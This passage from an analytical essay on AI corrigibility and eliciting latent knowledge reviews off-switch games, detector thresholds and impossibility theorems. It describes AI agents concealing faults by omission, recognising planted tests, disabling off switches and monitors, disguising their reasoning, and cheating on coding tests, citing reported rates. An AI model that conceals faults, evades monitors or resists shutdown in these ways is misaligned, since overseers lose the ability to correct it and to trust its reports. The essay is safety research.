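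Intentions are also harder to check than diamonds in one respect, because nobody can look at an intention directly, however simple the system's task is. In the easy diamond cases, the owner of the vault can open the door and look, so trainers know which answers to reward. Developers can partly make up for not being able to see a model's intentions by deliberately training it to have a particular aim and then asking it about that aim, but they can't be sure that aims which arose by accident work the same way.

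The system may not know the answer either. Gillen observes that a person can have a desire they can't realistically satisfy yet, and not know about it until they think about it. Someone who has never had enough money to stop working may sincerely say that they love their job too much to retire, then quit after winning the lottery. Similarly, a system with little power might be wrong when it honestly says that it would never resist its overseers.

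An overseer can avoid some of these difficulties by asking what the system did. She can sometimes check the answer to a question like "Did you leave anything out of the summary, and why?", so the system builds up a record. But there are as many such questions as there are things the system might have done, and asking about intentions was appealing because there were only a few of them.

Even an honest answer about intentions would not have helped with the invoices. If the billing agent left the dates out because its trainers liked short summaries, it could truthfully tell the engineer that it wasn't trying to mislead her, and she still wouldn't know about the dates.

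### Whether a roughly corrigible system repairs itself

The engineer wouldn't need to think of the right question if the agent brought up its own faults. Christiano's basin of attraction argument is that a system close enough to corrigible will do this. In his 2017 essay, he considers an agent that has only an approximate idea of its overseer's preferences but knows that she would like the approximation to get better. An agent that wants what she wants will therefore help to improve it, and if it builds another agent, it will try to give that agent her preferences and not its own distorted version of them. Christiano compares such systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, who drift back to the middle if they stray, rather than along a balance beam, where they could fall at any moment.

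If Christiano is right, checking corrigibility becomes much easier. An overseer would only have to confirm that the system was close enough to corrigible to help correct its remaining faults. Christiano thought this allowed people to treat failures as discrete events and stop worrying about slight imperfections. He admitted that the picture was simplified, and that some small changes to a mind would undoubtedly make it incorrigible.

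Gillen thinks the picture is misleading, because developers and their AI can fix only the problems that one of them can see. He compares them to someone building a new kind of cargo ship who can test it only on a lake, but must promise the customer that it will survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. On the lake, the builder finds leaks and problems with how the ship handles when loaded, and he fixes them fairly easily. After that, he learns nothing more from testing there. To prepare the ship for the ocean, he has to estimate the greatest stress that waves can cause, work out how strong each part must be, test the parts one by one, and allow for salt, rust and careless sailors. He can do this because he has a theory of what makes ships break.

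In Gillen's comparison, the storm stands for the situation of an AI that has helped to run ten large research projects, made approved improvements to itself, and thought hard about why it does what it does. Developers can't reproduce that situation in a test, and they have no good theory of how such an AI would differ from the one they tested. Gillen thinks the AI might notice some problems by introspection, but for most of the changes that matter it would be guessing how its future self will behave, just as the researchers are. He doesn't think a moderately strong desire to be truthful would help much, because the AI would answer honestly about anything it had noticed when asked, but the important faults are ones it hasn't noticed.

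This objection counts against relying on honest reports as much as against relying on the basin. But Gillen groups ELK with the early work on corrigibility by Soares and colleagues, as research that aims to understand why a safety property holds. He objects to approaches that depend on fixing flaws as they appear, such as relying on the basin. At a minimum, he wants developers to be able to read an AI's beliefs and desires and verify that these are its true ones, which is very close to asking for a solution to ELK that covers the system itself.

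A reader of Gillen's post asked why there couldn't be a middle ground, in which the AI starts to find its faults and reports them while it still wants to. Gillen agreed that there could be, but he expected most of the changes to be too quick for that. He said that a person who realises they don't endorse one of their habits usually realises it all at once. The reader replied that people often continue the habit for years afterwards, and that those who lose their religion often do so in stages, with growing suspicions along the way. Gillen thought religion was a decent analogy, but said that a stage can consist of a long build-up that the person doesn't acknowledge, followed by a crisis. He also conceded that the change could be gradual for an AI that defers to its overseer because she knows more than it does. Such an AI might notice the gap in knowledge closing and tell her.

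It is hard to know how confident to be in Gillen's conclusion that this way of building highly capable AI is "near guaranteed to fail". He reached it by imagining flaws that would pass every test and cause trouble later, and judging how likely each one was. He acknowledges that someone looking for such flaws may come up with many implausible ones, though he also thinks people are biased towards assuming that a design will work as intended. He grants that every problem developers catch improves the odds, but expects the improvement to level off quickly, though nobody has measured where it does.

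The objection is also much stronger for some systems than for others. An agent that redesigns itself and does research no person can follow will face conditions very different from its tests. An agent that moves billing records for a different customer every month is doing roughly what it did in its tests, so people are more likely to be able to see the faults that matter. For that agent, a tendency to help with its own repair could be very useful.

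Wei Dai criticises the basin argument in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) on the grounds that the overseer's own preferences may be mistaken, so a system that moves closer to them may be moving towards her mistakes. Like many powerful people, she might prefer advisers who tell her that she is right. The overseer and her corrigible AI together make up an agent with distorted values, so people have to assume that this combined agent will correct itself too. If it would, because there is a broad basin around human values, then a system that tried to learn those values directly might also recover from getting them slightly wrong, and corrigibility would lose much of its advantage.

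One reply to Dai's post was that corrigibility at least focuses on not making wrong preferences permanent. Dai was not convinced, since an overseer who dislikes hearing arguments against her moral beliefs might make those beliefs permanent herself. For the same reason, a system could report one of its faults honestly and be told by its overseer that it was not a fault.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

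Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants developers to train AI systems with corrigibility as their only goal, an approach he calls "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST). In *0. CAST* (2024), he describes corrigibility as a simple property that gives rise to obedience, transparency, caution and willingness to be shut down. Potham and Harms propose applying CAST to foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. Such a model's overriding objective would be to empower its principal, the person or group entitled to guide and correct it.

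On this view, honesty follows from corrigibility. A principal can't fix a flaw she doesn't know about, so a system that wants her to be able to fix its flaws will want her to know about them. Potham and Harms use the term "active transparency" for a system making its reasoning, uncertainties and potential flaws comprehensible to her without being asked. A billing agent of this kind would have put the four hundred dates at the top of its summary.

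It matters that corrigibility is the agent's only goal, because an agent that also wanted to finish as many migrations as possible would have a reason to keep quiet about a flaw that helped it finish more. According to a summary of Robert Wiblin's interview with Harms, earlier proposals were fragile because they combined corrigibility with a useful goal such as curing cancer.

Harms hopes that developers who aim for corrigibility will get honesty along with it, but Christiano suspects that they will have to solve much the same problem whichever they aim for. In a remark that Gillen quotes, Christiano says that an AI honestly telling people what is going on seems to get at the core of corrigibility, and that lying about tampering with a sensor seems to be the central way corrigibility fails. He expects corrigibility and ELK to have similar core difficulties, and thinks it is usually better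 to work on ELK because its goal is clearer.

Harms's argument is good if the system has the goal he describes, but a system with nearly that goal might not be honest. Gillen gives the example of a person and an AI designing the AI's next version together. The AI refrains from changing that version to suit itself only because the person doesn't want it to, so it has a strong incentive to let her make certain mistakes, or to encourage them. To prevent this, CAST relies on a strict preference against manipulating the principal. If training gets that preference slightly wrong, the system's reports may mislead her just when she is deciding what to correct.

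Potham and Harms again answer with the basin of attraction. They suggest that a system trained to be purely corrigible might find it useful to become better at empowering its principal. They call this a hypothesis, and it is open to Gillen's objection about faults that nobody has noticed, which Gillen writes that he has had some success explaining to Harms. In *AI Corrigibility Debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, Harms still considers focusing on corrigibility the most plausible way to build superintelligent AI without losing control of it, while Gillen doubts that it would make such a system behave better on an early enough attempt.

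Even if Harms is right about all of this, he has explained why a corrigible system would be honest, while an overseer has to infer whether a system is corrigible from the fact that it volunteers its faults. A system with a hidden objective might also volunteer some faults to seem trustworthy. No number of candid reports would therefore prove that a system is corrigible, though one proven case of deliberate concealment would show that it is not purely corrigible.

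Candid reports can still be good evidence of corrigibility if a deceptive agent would often fail to recognise a test. Suppose the engineer secretly plants ten faults in the agent's work, and that a corrigible agent would report all ten, while a deceptive agent would report only the faults it recognised as planted. If the deceptive agent has an 80 percent chance of recognising each one, it will report all ten only 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, of the time. If the engineer initially thought the two kinds of agent equally likely, ten reports should make her about 90 percent confident that hers is corrigible. But if a deceptive agent would have a 99 percent chance of recognising each planted fault, the same ten reports should raise her confidence only from 50 to about 53 percent.

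Potham and Harms plan tests with a similar purpose. They want to distinguish genuine compliance from deceptive obedience, and to offer models apparent opportunities to gain by turning on their principals. They also want to test whether corrigibility survives as models grow from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their paper is a research agenda and reports no results from these tests. Harms told Wiblin that effectively nobody was working full-time on corrigibility, and described his own plan as "extremely dangerous".

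An overseer can run tests like these without first solving ELK, and she can make them more informative by disguising the planted faults better. But she can plant only the kinds of fault she has thought of, so to test for invented dates, the engineer would have had to think of them first.

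## Formal models of how much an overseer must know to correct a system

Suppose the billing agent has finished its migration and proposes to send a reminder to every customer whose invoice looks overdue. Suppose also that the reminders are worth 10 to the company if the dates are sound (probability 0.8), but cost it 100 if too many of the dates are invented (probability 0.2). Sending them without knowing whether the dates are sound is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average, so an engineer with no further information should switch the agent off every time, and she gains 0. If the agent tells her honestly whether the dates are sound, she lets it go ahead only when they are, and gains 8 on average.

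So honest reports are worth 8 to her. Formal models of correction help work out how much of that value she could get from worse information, and whether the agent would have any reason to wait for her decision.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an AI that can disable its own off switch. The AI is considering one action, which is worth *U* to a human. She knows *U* but the AI doesn't, and the AI aims to maximize her payoff. It moves first, and can either act without consulting her, which gives her *U*, or switch itself off, which gives her 0. It can also propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the AI off.

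A rational human allows the action exactly when *U* is positive. Waiting therefore gets the AI all of the good cases and none of the bad ones, while its best alternative is worth the larger of E[*U*] and 0. The difference, which measures its incentive to leave the switch alone, is

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] · Pr(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · Pr(*U* < 0) }.

Δ can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the AI thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. With the numbers for the reminders, the first term is 8 and the second is 20, so Δ is 8. The AI has an incentive to wait because the decision then goes to somebody who knows whether the action is good, which is also why the engineer wants honest reports.

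The incentive shrinks as the AI becomes surer of what the human wants or less sure of her judgment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler can't tell whether the car is doing it, so the car shouldn't offer him an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) works out the AI's choice for any beliefs it might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that this choice depends on only five statistics.

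In this game, only the human has the information that matters. The billing case is nearly the reverse. The agent hardly needs to ask whether the engineer wants accurate dates, and only the agent knows which dates it invented.

### When the human and the AI see different things

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side see only part of the situation. In one of their examples, a human wants an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The AI knows whether the code for the job is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth the following to both of them:

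| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human does best by switching it off on version 1.0 and letting the code run on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well. So the AI bypasses the off switch half the time, although it wants exactly what the human wants and she makes no mistakes. It does so because a human who knows its strategy can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, which she couldn't do if it asked every time.

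If the AI could first tell her honestly which kind of code it had, she would allow the code in both of the good combinations, the average would rise to 2, and the AI could wait every time. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, there is a best pair of strategies in which it always defers. The same is true if the human already sees everything the AI sees.

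Giving the human some of the missing information can make the AI defer less. In a variant of the example, the human's computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If she can see only the first digit, the best pair of strategies has the AI always wait and earns an average of 1. If she can see the full version number, the best pair earns an average of 4/3, but the AI runs one of the two kinds of code without asking. Letting the AI send more messages can also make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding a single message to those the AI can send changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

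More information or more messages never lower the average payoff in the game when both sides play as well as possible, so the human is not worse off by that measure. But she loses the chance to intervene. Garber and colleagues argue that this loss can matter because the payoff may not capture everything she cares about, and an overseer who wants an off switch presumably suspects that it doesn't.

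The AI in these games has no reason to lie because it shares the human's payoff, and the human interprets its messages correctly because she knows its strategy. The only obstacle to informing her is the limit on how much it can say. ELK is about the obstacles that these assumptions remove. Garber and colleagues found that even an AI that wanted only what the human wanted could prefer to keep her less informed if she doesn't think about what its decision to wait implies. Giving her more information can then make the outcome worse, because she acts on it without allowing for what the AI would have done anyway.

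### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, asked what has to be true of an AI and its overseer together for the off switch to protect her. Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep a person talking for as long as possible. It could influence whether she tells it to stop, and it could also ignore her and open a new chat window. They set three conditions:

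- **Obedience:** if the human requests shutdown, the system shuts down with probability 1.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, she should expect letting the system continue to be worse than shutting it down.
- **Caution:** shutting the system down does no harm on average, so its expected value to her is at least 0.

Carey and Everitt include caution because a system could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. They prove that if a system is obedient and cautious and ensures the human is vigilant, its expected value to her is at least 0. Whatever she observes, she stops the system if continuing looks worse than stopping, and otherwise continuing is at least as good. Overall, she therefore does at least as well as if she had always stopped it, and caution guarantees that always stopping it would have done no harm.

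Obedience and caution concern what happens when the system stops. Vigilance is the condition that involves the overseer's knowledge, but it doesn't require her to know much, since a human who always requests shutdown is vigilant however little she can see. The engineer who knows nothing about the dates and switches the agent off every time satisfies the theorem exactly, with a gain of 0. Carey and Everitt point out that a human who knows more about what the agent will do can be vigilant with fewer shutdowns. In the illustration, avoiding the unnecessary shutdowns would have gained the engineer 8.

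To avoid them, she needs to know how the agent's reports relate to the facts. One agent might write "no problems found" after every migration, while another writes it only when the dates are sound. If the first agent writes it, the engineer should still put the probability of invented dates at 0.2, so vigilance requires her to switch the agent off. If the second agent writes it, she should let it send the reminders and gain 10. Carey and Everitt calculate expected value from the agent's actual policy, so to be vigilant without stopping everything, she must know which of the two agents wrote the summary, which a solution to ELK would tell her.

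Earlier proposals for keeping control of AI systems don't supply this knowledge. One proposal, utility indifference, compensates an agent for being shut down so that it has no reason to seek or avoid a shutdown request. Carey and Everitt can show that this keeps the human safe only by assuming, among other things, that an indifferent agent leaves her vigilant. Their own algorithm turns the three conditions into constraints on the agent, but to apply it directly, developers would need to write down what the human really values. They admit that an agent with this information would have little need for her instructions. To help people stay vigilant in practice, they suggest having AI advisers debate a plan, training the agent to describe the consequences of its plans, and using interpretability tools to detect lies.

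### How good a detector has to be

Methods like these would catch some faults and miss others. Suppose the engineer has a detector that examines each migration and raises an alarm if it finds signs of invented dates. It might be a second agent, a tool that reads the first agent's activations, or the first agent's own imperfectly honest confession. It gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the good cases and catches a fraction *c* of the bad ones. If she switches the agent off when she gets an alarm and otherwise lets it go ahead, her average gain is

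0.8 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − *c*) × 100 = 7.6 − 20(1 − *c*).

If *c* is above 62 percent, this is more than the 0 she gets by always switching the agent off. Partial transparency, in the form of a detector that catches 90 percent of bad cases, would earn her 5.6, or 70 percent of what perfectly honest reports would earn.

If the loss is 10,000 instead of 100 and everything else stays the same, the average gain becomes 7.6 − 2,000(1 − *c*), so the detector has to catch more than 99.62 percent of bad cases. A detector that catches 90 percent would lose her about 192 each time she relied on it, so she should go back to switching the agent off. The miss rate she can accept is inversely proportional to the size of the loss. For any finite loss, an imperfect detector can be good enough, but for a very large loss it may have to be better than anybody could build.

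The overseer also needs evidence of how good the detector is, which she can get by planting bad cases. If the detector catches every planted case, she needs 7 of them to be 95 percent confident that it catches more than 62 percent of bad cases, since 0.62^7 is about 0.035. To be equally confident that it catches more than 99.62 percent, she needs 787. Both calculations assume that the planted cases are as hard to catch as the real ones, which is doubtful if the agent can recognise the planted ones.

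The threshold depends just as much on what she would do without the detector. If bad cases had a probability of only 0.05 and cost 100, she would let the agent go ahead by default, because doing so every time would be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. A detector with 5 percent false alarms would then improve on that default if it caught more than 9.5 percent of bad cases. Very weak evidence is therefore useful to an overseer who would otherwise trust the agent, but one who would otherwise stop it needs much better evidence to start trusting it.

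### Five objectives in order of priority

Developers might try to build an agent that keeps its overseer informed as part of its purpose. Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes an agent for the partially observable off-switch game that pursues five objectives. In order of priority, they are:

1. **Deference.** The agent scores +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
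2. **Switch access.** It loses points for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness.** It scores +1 if every sentence it sends is true and −1 otherwise.
4. **Caution.** It loses points for actions that change what it could achieve on a range of other goals, which discourages irreversible steps.
5. **Usefulness.** It scores between −*B* and *B* for the task itself.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅. A lie lowers the truthfulness score by 2, which reduces the sum by 2α₃. It could add at most α₄ + 2*B*α₅ through the two lower objectives, and Nayebi requires 2α₃ to be larger than this, so the agent never gains by lying. Nayebi also requires 2α₁ to exceed 2α₃ + α₄ + 2*B*α₅, so no gain in truthfulness, caution and usefulness can outweigh the loss from acting without approval. If the agent had to choose between waiting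 while lying and acting while telling the truth, it would wait and lie. It never faces that choice in the model, because it can always wait and either say something true or say nothing.

Nayebi proves that, with these weights, the best policy in a single round always waits, leaves the switch alone, sends only true messages and avoids irreversible effects, and is as useful as it can be within those limits. This covers all the 2015 conditions except the one about building further agents, which he treats separately. Because the agent is rewarded for waiting regardless of what anyone knows, it also avoids the odd results that Garber and colleagues found when they varied what each side knew.

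The truthfulness score is the difficult part, because computing it means comparing the agent's sentence with what the agent observed and with the true state of the world, *S*, which neither the agent nor the human observes. A definition can still refer to *S*, but a trainer has to go by her own beliefs, and the agent that scores best is then the evaluation simulator. Friedl and colleagues' theorem, that training on behaviour can't rule out such a simulator, applies to this kind of scoring. The third objective therefore assumes a solution to ELK.

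Nayebi allows for errors in the scores. If the learned total score is never wrong by more than ε_model, and the agent's policy falls short of the best one by at most ε_ctrl, then the probability that it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or does something irreversible is at most

*C* · (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model),

where *C* is a constant that depends on the gaps between the weights. In the abstract, he describes this error as a mean-squared error, which could be small even if a few cases were badly wrong. But the theorem uses the largest error over everything that could happen. Suppose there is a single possible case in which the trainer's score counts a lie as the truth. The total is then wrong by 2α₃ in that case, and substituting this into the formula gives a bound greater than 4. Since no probability can exceed 1, the theorem then says nothing about how often the agent fails. The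 diamond's owner needs a guarantee for the one plan in which the photograph fools her, and the bound gives her none.

In an earlier version of the paper, Nayebi (2025) suggested estimating truthfulness with tests of factual accuracy like TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt language models to repeat common misconceptions. He described the remaining work as an ordinary machine-learning problem of covering enough cases and evaluating them well. Such tests are a reasonable way to train a system not to repeat misconceptions, but people already know the answers to all of TruthfulQA's questions. In the more modest 2026 version, he presents the framework as a guide to what developers should learn to estimate and states that it is not a finished solution for current language models.

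The billing agent could get a perfect truthfulness score without mentioning the dates. An agent that sends no message gets +1 because it says nothing false, and so does one whose summary is accurate but leaves out the four hundred dates. Nayebi writes that the caution objective blocks true statements that mislead people towards irreversible outcomes. But a wrong date isn't obviously irreversible if anyone with the paper invoice could correct it.

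Any reason the agent has to volunteer information comes from the fifth objective. In the file-deletion game, an agent that has to wait can raise its usefulness score by telling the human which kind of code it has, since she will then make a better decision. That works when the score reflects what she wants, but corrigibility is supposed to protect her when it doesn't. An agent whose score counted completed migrations would tell her whichever true things made her most likely to approve the migration.

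### What the guarantee of net benefit assumes

Nayebi also proves that his agent benefits the human, in the sense that the expected value of the task is at least 0. The proof uses Carey and Everitt's theorem, which applies because the agent is obedient, the human is vigilant, and shutdown is harmless on average. The agent is obedient because it waits for approval and sends only true messages.

Only the first of these statements is a result about the agent, and it doesn't depend on the agent's messages being true. Obedience requires the system to stop when the human tells it to, which an agent that waits for approval will do whether or not it has lied to her. Nayebi assumes vigilance and caution. His definition of vigilance requires the human to switch the agent off whenever, given what she sees and what the agent has told her, she should expect the action to do more harm than stopping. If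 the agent lies, a vigilant human has to allow for that. The proof would also hold for an agent that sent random sentences to an overseer who ignored them and always switched it off.

The theorem guarantees only that the engineer gains at least 0, which she can arrange without any truthful messages. Truthful messages might raise her gain from 0 towards 8, but the proof doesn't measure this. Nayebi himself shows that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. For example, an agent can be corrigible and harmful if its overseer lets harmful actions through.

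His results for agents that act over many rounds apply more narrowly than they might seem to. They allow for an agent that builds other agents, and they bound the chance that it gradually escapes control. But they require the gaps between the weights to be large compared with everything the agent could gain in later rounds. The gap that protects caution is smaller than α₄, and it has to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum of weights that is itself more than 4α₄, where γ is how much the agent values each round relative to the one before. So γ must be less than 1/9. Such an agent hardly cares what happens three rounds from now, which may make it safer but also makes it a poor model of an agent that works alone for nine hours.

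### What a checker can decide

Nayebi considers an agent that an attacker has modified in some unknown way and proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. An overseer who can inspect the agent's code therefore has no general method for confirming, without asking the agent anything, that it will stay corrigible.

The proof relies on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for all programs. For any program *P*, one can build an agent that only runs *P* and then, if *P* stops, does one forbidden thing. This agent violates corrigibility exactly when *P* stops. A checker that worked for every agent would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

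This obstacle is different from ELK. The checker can read all of the agent's code, so nothing is hidden from it, and an honest report wouldn't help because the agent doesn't know whether *P* will stop. The result leaves open whether people can verify the particular agent they have. Engineers often prove useful things about particular programs, usually because they wrote those programs to make such proofs possible, but nobody writes a neural network's weights that way.

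Checking becomes feasible if the overseer asks only about a limited number of steps. Nayebi proves that a randomized algorithm can then decide whether the agent is safe, in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the description of the agent and its environment. The developer could convince an outside auditor of the answer without revealing the model's weights or its users' data. He suggests the limit could match the length of modern red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

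An agent that behaves well until the limit and misbehaves afterwards would pass. An agent that misbehaves rarely would also pass quite often if the overseer checks it only by running it, because a thousand trial runs have about a 99 percent chance of missing something that happens once in 100,000 runs. The billing agent might pass even a perfect check, because Nayebi's definition of corrigibility over many rounds doesn't include truthfulness, although truthfulness is one of the agent's five objectives. The definition requires an agent to shut down on request, leave the switch alone, build only corrigible agents and otherwise pursue its task.

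### Paying an agent as if it had refused correction

The agents in the off-switch games either want what the human wants or are rewarded for waiting. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson 2025, accepted by ICML in 2026) instead describes a way to turn almost any goal into one that gives the agent no reason to resist changes to that goal.

In Hudson's example, an agent must cross a grid to reach a target. The direct route passes a tile that sometimes sends a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere on the grid disables these requests. If the developers don't intervene, the agent takes the direct route and refuses to shut down. If they forbid refusal, it detours to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it goes out of its way to trigger requests.

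The transformation begins by letting the agent refuse any correction at no cost, so that it has no reason to spend effort on other ways of preventing one. The agent then predicts how much reward each action would bring if it refused all corrections. It receives this predicted amount as soon as it chooses the action, plus a small bonus if it chooses to accept corrections. It gets nothing for later consequences. As an illustration, let reaching the target be worth 10 by the direct route and 9 with the detour, let the tile request a shutdown half the time, and let the bonus be 0.1:

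| Choice | Value under the original goal | Payment after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now does best by taking the direct route and accepting shutdown. Hudson proves that the transformation works for any goal that assigns no value to its own preservation, and that the transformation does not reduce performance until somebody requests a correction.

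The approach depends entirely on the agent's predictions of reward, which come from a second output of the same neural network, called a critic. Hudson considers it reasonable to treat the critic's predictions as the agent's beliefs, because both outputs draw on the same information and processing. This may be true, but ELK researchers have learned to doubt such claims, because an output with access to a network's knowledge may not report it.

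These predictions are nonetheless much easier to check than answers about a hidden diamond. Developers record the agent's reward, so when nobody requests a correction, they can compare it with the prediction. The harder predictions are about what would have happened if the agent had refused a correction that it accepted. For these, Hudson suggests that during training the agent's choice to accept should take effect only with some probability, which decreases as training goes on, so that the critic can learn what happens when a correction doesn't go through. Developers can safely do this on a grid, but they would be less willing to let a powerful system carry on after telling it to stop, just to check its prediction.

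Errors in these predictions could bring back the behaviour the transformation is meant to remove. If the critic in the illustration confused refusing a shutdown with accepting one, it would value the direct route at 5 and the detour at 9, and the agent would press the button. Developers who knew about the button would notice this, but in a richer environment they may not know all the ways the agent could prevent a correction, which is why Hudson wanted to avoid listing them.

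Checking the critic's predictions also doesn't show whether the agent deserved the reward. If an engineer misses the invented dates and gives the migration full marks, a critic that predicted full marks was correct. The developers have then elicited what the agent knows about its score, but not what it knows about the invoices.

Hudson acknowledges that the transformation doesn't make an agent keep its overseer informed, and leaves this to the goal that developers start with. The transformation does remove one motive for concealment that Soares and colleagues described, which is to avoid being changed. But it removes this motive completely only when concealment takes some effort, and leaving a sentence out of a summary takes none. Hudson writes in a footnote that the transformation doesn't strictly discourage effortless ways of preventing corrections, and recommends designing the channel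 for corrections so that disrupting it always takes some effort.

Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal to them in a prompt. The models had to write code that passed a series of tests, which was impossible without cheating. A fourth model monitored their reasoning and would shut them down if it found they intended to cheat. When the goal was simply to pass the tests and the models knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 percent of the time and tried to disguise their reasoning 17 percent of the time. With the transformed goal, these figures fell to 1 percent and 0.1 percent, though the models still cheated 92 percent of the time. The overseer could correct them because the monitor caught nearly all of the cheating. The monitor had also caught nearly all of it under the original goal, because the models were bad at disguising their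 reasoning.

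## The impossibility theorem for eliciting latent knowledge and whether it covers reports about oneself

Nayebi's agent is truthful only if its trainers can score statements about things they can't observe. Friedl and colleagues studied what training produces when trainers can't score such statements. In one of their examples, an AI agent predicts whether code is correct, and a human engineer supplies the feedback. She judges ordinary code well, but some code contains faults too subtle for her to find, and the developers want the agent to be honest about that code too.

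### How the model represents training

Friedl and colleagues use a causal influence diagram, which shows each variable as a point, with arrows to it from the variables it depends on. The code example has five variables: the code itself, whether it is correct (*Y*), the agent's answer (*D*), the engineer's judgment (*E*) and the agent's score (*U*). The agent chooses *D* and scores 1 if its answer matches the engineer's judgment and 0 if it doesn't. The other variables follow probability distributions.

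When the engineer can tell whether the code works, *Y* is observable and the diagram has an arrow from *Y* to *E*. When she can't, *Y* is latent and the diagram has no such arrow, so her judgment depends only on how the code looks to her.

Circumstances can change, for instance if the developers switch from taking code from students to taking it from attackers who hide faults in it. A policy is a rule for choosing an answer from what the agent sees, and Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map from circumstances to policies. Two agents can therefore follow the same policy throughout training and still differ, because they would follow different policies in other circumstances. An agent is robustly capable on a set of circumstances if its policy earns the highest possible average score in each of them.

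The agent also has its own diagram, which represents its beliefs and may be wrong. An honest answer is the agent's best guess according to this diagram, whether or not the guess is true.

### When an honest agent is also truthful

Friedl and colleagues use football referees to show how an honest answer can be false. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time. When they wrongly report a player offside and he repeats it, he is honest but mistaken, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has all the information he needs, because his linesmen are always right, but he wrongly believes that someone has bribed them and overrules a correct report.

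If the agent has neither problem, its observations are enough to determine the value of *Y* and its model of the world is good. Friedl and colleagues prove that above some level of capability, such an agent's best guess about *Y* is always right, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt that an agent that performs nearly optimally in a wide enough range of circumstances must have a nearly correct model of its world. If the agent's probabilities are off by at most 0.2, it gives the true value a probability of at least 0.8, so no other value can be its best guess. The same conclusion holds for any error below 0.5.

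This helps trainers who can recognise the truth. They can't reward honesty directly because they can't see the agent's beliefs, but they can reward true answers. An agent trying to earn that reward does best by giving its best guess. Similarly, a referee should call what he believes if an infallible video review will check all his calls after the match.

### When the evaluator makes predictable mistakes

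The engineer can make mistakes. Suppose she overlooks a certain kind of time-zone bug in 60 percent of the programs that contain it, and passes them. The agent recognises the bug but can't predict which of these programs she will pass. Answering "correct" matches her judgment 60 percent of the time, and answering "faulty" matches it 40 percent of the time. The agent therefore scores highest by calling the code correct even though it believes the code is faulty.

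If she passed only 40 percent of these programs, the honest answer would score better. Her mistakes make dishonesty score better only when the agent's best guess about her verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Friedl and colleagues call such mistakes learnable. A slip of the finger isn't learnable, because nobody can predict it. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator.

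The proof covers less than the word "every" suggests, because robust capability concerns only the circumstances of training. The proof therefore shows only that the agent repeats the engineer's mistakes in those circumstances. An agent that had learned to be honest about everything except time-zone bugs could score just as well as a complete simulator.

Christiano and colleagues suggest ways to make such mistakes rare. Trainers could penalise an answer only when the engineer is confident that another is better, and an AI critic could point out how she might be wrong, so that she withholds judgment more often. They estimate that if a method needs 10,000 examples to train an honest reporter, it can tolerate only an error rate significantly below 1 in 10,000.

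### When the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training

Now suppose the developers train the agent only on code that the engineer fully understands, so all her feedback is correct. An honest agent and a simulator then both get full marks, like the two reporters in the vault story, and differ only on the attackers' code, where she makes mistakes. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem is that a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce the simulator in this situation.

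The theorem shows that a method may produce a simulator, but it doesn't give the probability. It would apply equally to a method that produced a simulator once in a million runs and to one that produced an honest agent once in a million runs. An engineer who wanted a guarantee should reject both, but one who would accept partial transparency would gladly use the first. To choose between actual methods, she needs experiments on whether honesty carries over from one kind of question to another.

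The theorem relies heavily on its definition of indifference. A method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either of them. Once Friedl and colleagues have shown that the simulator gets the maximum score, it follows almost immediately that an indifferent method may produce it. Christiano and colleagues made the same argument informally in 2021. The formal version is useful mainly because it shows which assumptions developers would have to break.

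The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. But a method that rewards only behaviour isn't necessarily indifferent, because its learning algorithm may produce some kinds of agent more readily than others. The theorem doesn't cover such a method if the developers know that it favours honest agents, but does if they only hope so, because the definition of indifference refers to what they know.

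### Ways round the theorem

The theorem rests on the following assumptions:

- The developers' feedback depends on the agent's behaviour and other things they can observe, but not on the agent's beliefs.
- The training method is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training.
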